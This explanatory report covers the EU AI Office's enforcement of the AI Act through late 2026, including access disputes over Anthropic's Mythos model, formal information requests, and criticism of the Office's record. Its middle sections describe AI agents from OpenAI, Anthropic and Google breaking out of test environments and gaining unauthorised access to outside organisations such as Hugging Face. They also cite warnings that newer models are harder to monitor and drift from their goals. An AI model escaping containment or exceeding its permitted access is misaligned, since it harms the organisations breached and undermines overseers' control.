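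The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the Office could not easily hire. Its 60 members serve two-year terms and advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its main formal power is to send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which gives the Office a reason to evaluate the model but doesn't oblige it to. The panel is new, and at its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, members were still defining its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then it had contributed questions to the Office's first requests for information.

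ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CNECT and its cybersecurity unit, but this support covers only one of the systemic risks the Office has to watch.

The Office can also learn about problems from people other than the provider. It has opened three channels, which the European Commission described when enforcement began:

- a complaint tool, through which anyone can report providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises;
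- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or GPAI models;
- a channel for downstream providers, the companies that build systems on somebody else's model.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the third channel rests on a legal right to complain that a model's provider has broken its duties under the Act. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision on a fine.

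The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for supervising GPAI models. An employee may know about a worrying test result that the company left out of its documents. Without a tip, the Office would be unlikely to know to ask for it.

### The Mythos episode

In spring 2026 the Commission tried to get access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had introduced in April, although it did not yet have the power to demand access. Officials feared that attackers could use the model to exploit weaknesses in important computer systems. Selected organisations could test Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, but it was not available in the EU.

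The Commission first relied on the Code of Practice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued on 17 April that Anthropic, as a signatory, had to assess and mitigate risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). This gave the Commission grounds to ask how Anthropic was handling the risks, but no right to test the model.

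Anthropic then declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier responded that once the Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

In late May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to press Anthropic's leadership in person over access to its Mythos model. A person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that any decision would probably need US government approval (*EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, carried by the Miami Herald). Quartz (2026) added that the US government had already blocked some of Anthropic's attempts to widen the programme, citing national security.

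Anthropic agreed over the following weekend to let ENISA join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After a US export order, some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access while ENISA was shut out, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). ENISA seems never to have had working access. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

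By then, the Commission had secured several meetings about the model's abilities, their implications for European cybersecurity and Anthropic's plans for Glasswing. According to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, the Commission had made limited progress in learning about the vulnerabilities that Mythos could reveal.

ENISA received the model, by then Mythos 5, in September and began testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The delay was about three months, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

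The Commission announced the access more than five weeks after its powers began, so the threat of a formal demand may have helped. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the access went to ENISA, not to the AI Office for an evaluation under Article 92. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a compulsory request would work. It does show that the US government could obstruct such a request, which the Act cannot prevent. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that the Commission had ordered it to open, the company could argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent, and the Act allows fines only for breaches that are one or the other.

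### Is the Office equal to the task?

After the Mythos affair, the MEP Piotr Müller asked Commissioner Henna Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen pointed to the Office's technical staff and ENISA's support, and added that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

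Critics doubt that this is enough. Axel Voss wanted a team almost three times as large, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that it was "hard to understand" why the Office was so much less ambitious than UK AISI. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, stressed expertise more than staff size. He argued that to decide where rules should apply pressure, a regulator needs people who understand in detail how companies train and deploy models.

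Another worry is that the Office depends on what companies disclose. Virkkunen's answer partly addresses this, because a provider that hides information or refuses access now risks a fine. But the Office has to suspect that something is missing before it can ask for it.

A safety unit of about 40 people, with help from the panel and contractors, can probably examine a few models closely. It is unlikely to manage that for every major release, so the Office will have to choose which models to examine and rely on the providers' own reports for the rest.

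## What has the AI Office enforced so far, and how is its record judged?

By 6 December 2026, four months after its powers over providers of general-purpose AI began, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings, corrective order or fine against any of them. It was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations that summer.

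### A year of cooperation

From August 2025 to August 2026, GPAI providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. MLex reported at the start of this period that the Commission was relying on alerts from the Scientific Panel to look into possible violations. But experts could apply to join the panel until mid-September 2025, and the Commission did not appoint them until June 2026, so for about ten months the panel had no members who could send an alert.

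The AI Office therefore had to rely on persuasion. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers and who saw the approach at first hand, calls it "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies had time to check whether their models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic risk, draft their documentation, appoint an EU representative and decide whether to sign the Code of Practice.

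Cooperation worked poorly on copyright. Many developers had published only cursory information about their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some had not answered the Commission's informal questions. These developers may not all have been in breach, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. Still, a company that ignored an informal letter during that year risked very little.

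### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a title that Mätzler thought understated the request's importance. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received one, but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

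She described the contents in that interview and again on 9 October, in remarks quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

| Subject | What the Commission wanted to know | Who was asked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of | Some developers of the most advanced models |
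| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside | Some developers of the most advanced models |
| Monitoring | How developers track the use of a model after its release | Some developers of the most advanced models |
| Copyright | How the company complies with EU copyright rules | More than 30 companies |

According to a Reuters interview with Virkkunen, published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, however, more than 30 companies received the questions about safety and security, with those about transparency and copyright following later. Euractiv's version is probably right, because it fits better with Mätzler's report that only providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, on their duties under Article 55.

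Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had not sent the safety request to all providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright request went to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not replied to informal questions. The Office was therefore using its new power mainly to get information that providers had not supplied during the cooperative year.

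Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies also received requests. Formal requests may be especially useful with these companies, since neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has signed the Code and the Office can't expect the same voluntary reporting from them.

According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine for not answering only if it ignores that too. By 9 October Virkkunen was assessing the responses.

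### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, had left its testing environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on two OpenAI models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the event an unprecedented security incident. Anthropic then said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 18 September Google reported a similar case involving three companies (Soares, 2026).

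The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained in late July that Europe had met the Hugging Face incident with "silence". At most, that was true of the Commission's public statements. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. By 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News. The Office therefore knew about both companies' incidents before it had the power to demand anything from them.

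Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews reported in an article summarised by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests were public by 9 October, when Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them in a headline.

The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These details come from a Commission spokesperson's comments, which the news site Rapporteur quoted and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised.

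The question about the number of incidents is perhaps the most important, because the public knows only of those that companies chose to disclose. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. Its experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, and that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, Bot Mutiny wrote. They also said that more capable models tended to drift further from the goals their developers had set.

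### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption settles the matter. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to argue, as the Commission might, that an escaped agent has in effect been "put into service", the Act's term for supplying a system for use. That seems right, since nobody supplied the agent to anyone. Scannell thinks the drafters did not foresee this problem, in which case the remedy would be to amend the Act.

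A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, partly agreed. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Bot Mutiny reports that Euronews supported this argument by noting that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

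The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it less clearly shows that the Act contains one. The exemption depends on what the developer was doing and whether it had released the model, while the official's test depends on where the effects were felt. The Commission could answer that an exemption for testing covers only what happens inside the test. A court might accept that, but would be filling a gap in the text.

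The official's argument may also be stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. It requires an effect on the EU market, and in October the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had hit any EU-based organisations.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also argue that a company which uses a model for its own everyday work has already put it into service, even if no customer has it. This argument would apply only if the models involved were being used that way at the time.

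The Commission's authority is probably clearest over the models that the two companies already sell in the EU. The companies must assess the risk of losing control of those models and keep them secure, and nobody disputes that these duties apply. If the same staff and methods failed to contain a model during testing, the Office has good reason to ask whether they are adequate for the released models. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, which also supports such questions, although she did not say how this fits with the exemption.

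If Scannell is right, the Office has no power over a new model while its developer knows least about what the model can do. If the official is right, a developer could face enforcement in Brussels over a test it ran in California on a model it never meant to sell in Europe.

### Requests for information and formal proceedings

The Commission had only asked the two companies for information, which it can do without suspecting a breach, but some news reports made the Office's action sound more advanced than that. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said in its summary that the EU "is investigating" the companies, and The Next Web used the same verb in a headline, though the verb was fair in its everyday sense.

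Formal proceedings are a separate step and can end in a fine. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them against OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said this could happen that month or slip to January. Stanciuc wrote that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies.

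### Has the Office been bold enough?

Days before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". The letter argued that the credibility of the whole regime depended on penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The signatories wanted to make their case before the first decisions so that it would not look like criticism after the fact.

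Touzet also said that because the Office has so few people, it should concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models, and should not wait for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control merely because there had been no visible "warning shot".

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Euronews (2026) that "enforcement should not be headline-driven." She urged the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and to also ask whether providers had properly considered fundamental rights and risks to society. In November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, elected her one of its two co-chairs.

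The first requests partly satisfied both. The Office put its safety questions to a few leading developers, as Touzet had wanted, and sent copyright questions to a much wider group. But none of the subjects Virkkunen made public was about fundamental rights, and the follow-up in October concerned the kind of incident that makes headlines. Lazaro Cabrera's worry therefore still stands, though the Office could hardly have ignored the incidents.

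The MEP Axel Voss was harsher, although he belongs to the same party as von der Leyen. He accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI, said its working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field, and said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk (2026) took these remarks from a Politico report for *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Voss spoke after the August requests but before the October ones became public, so he was judging a record of a few weeks. His complaint about working methods is stronger, because the Commission took about two months to move from its first talks with the two companies to formal questions about the incidents, and Google reported another incident in the meantime.

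The New York Times gave a gloomier account on 27 September, based on more than 20 interviews. Its reporters, Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, described the Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale, according to Uuk's summary. They blamed fears about competitiveness, the delay to the high-risk rules, and shortages of staff and money. They also wrote that enforcement was unclear in the case of the Hugging Face breach. This is a well-supported criticism of the EU's approach to AI but a less fair one of the AI Office, because EU lawmakers decided on the delay and the Office doesn't set its own budget.

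Voss and the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei are both concerned about liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Voss said the subject had been neglected since the start of the current term. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of deciding which company in a chain is responsible. Better enforcement would not address this concern, because a Commission fine on a developer would not compensate an organisation that the developer's model had broken into.

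By November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, had written to the heads of EU governments together with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reported that they wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and argued that the EU should therefore be able to check such claims, for example about the computing power used in training.

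Industry views differ, and some technology companies say the EU's rules are already outdated. Virkkunen rejected this in her Reuters interview, arguing that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. Her answer is reasonable for the duties, which are broad enough to cover agents, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about testing.

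The Digital SME Alliance wanted the EU to respond more forcefully, and the heads of the largest developers have also asked for restraint. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up. According to Soares, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. That makes it somewhat awkward for their companies to argue that Brussels' safety questions go too far.

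### Pressure from Washington

The US government objects to the EU's digital rules in general. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the bloc would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. He has also called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

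Virkkunen replied at a conference in the autumn that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. According to Uuk, she said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI safety. The US midterm elections in November gave the Commission some hope, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new majority, although she expected this to take time.

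It is hard to tell whether American pressure has slowed the AI Office. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners were weighing the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of stricter regulation, but the report concerned new rules, not the enforcement of existing ones. The Google fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company despite the threats. A case against OpenAI and Anthropic would also be harder than most to present as an attack on American business because, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October.

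### National authorities

Much of the Act lies outside the Office's control. Since 2 August 2026, national authorities have enforced the bans on certain AI practices and the new transparency rules for most AI systems that run on another company's model, such as an online shop's chatbot. Their work grew on 2 December, when a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people who have not consented. The grace period for older systems to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect ended the same day.

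Some of these authorities have been slow to get ready, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. When enforcement began, the European Commission was still reminding member states that its success would depend on "properly designated and adequately resourced" authorities, which suggests that some countries had not yet done their part. Some governments had begun work by 18 November, since Uuk reports that they compared their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board.

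Where an authority is missing or short of staff, people are less protected against banned or unlabelled systems than in a better-prepared country. The AI Office usually can't step in, because most of these systems are outside its powers.
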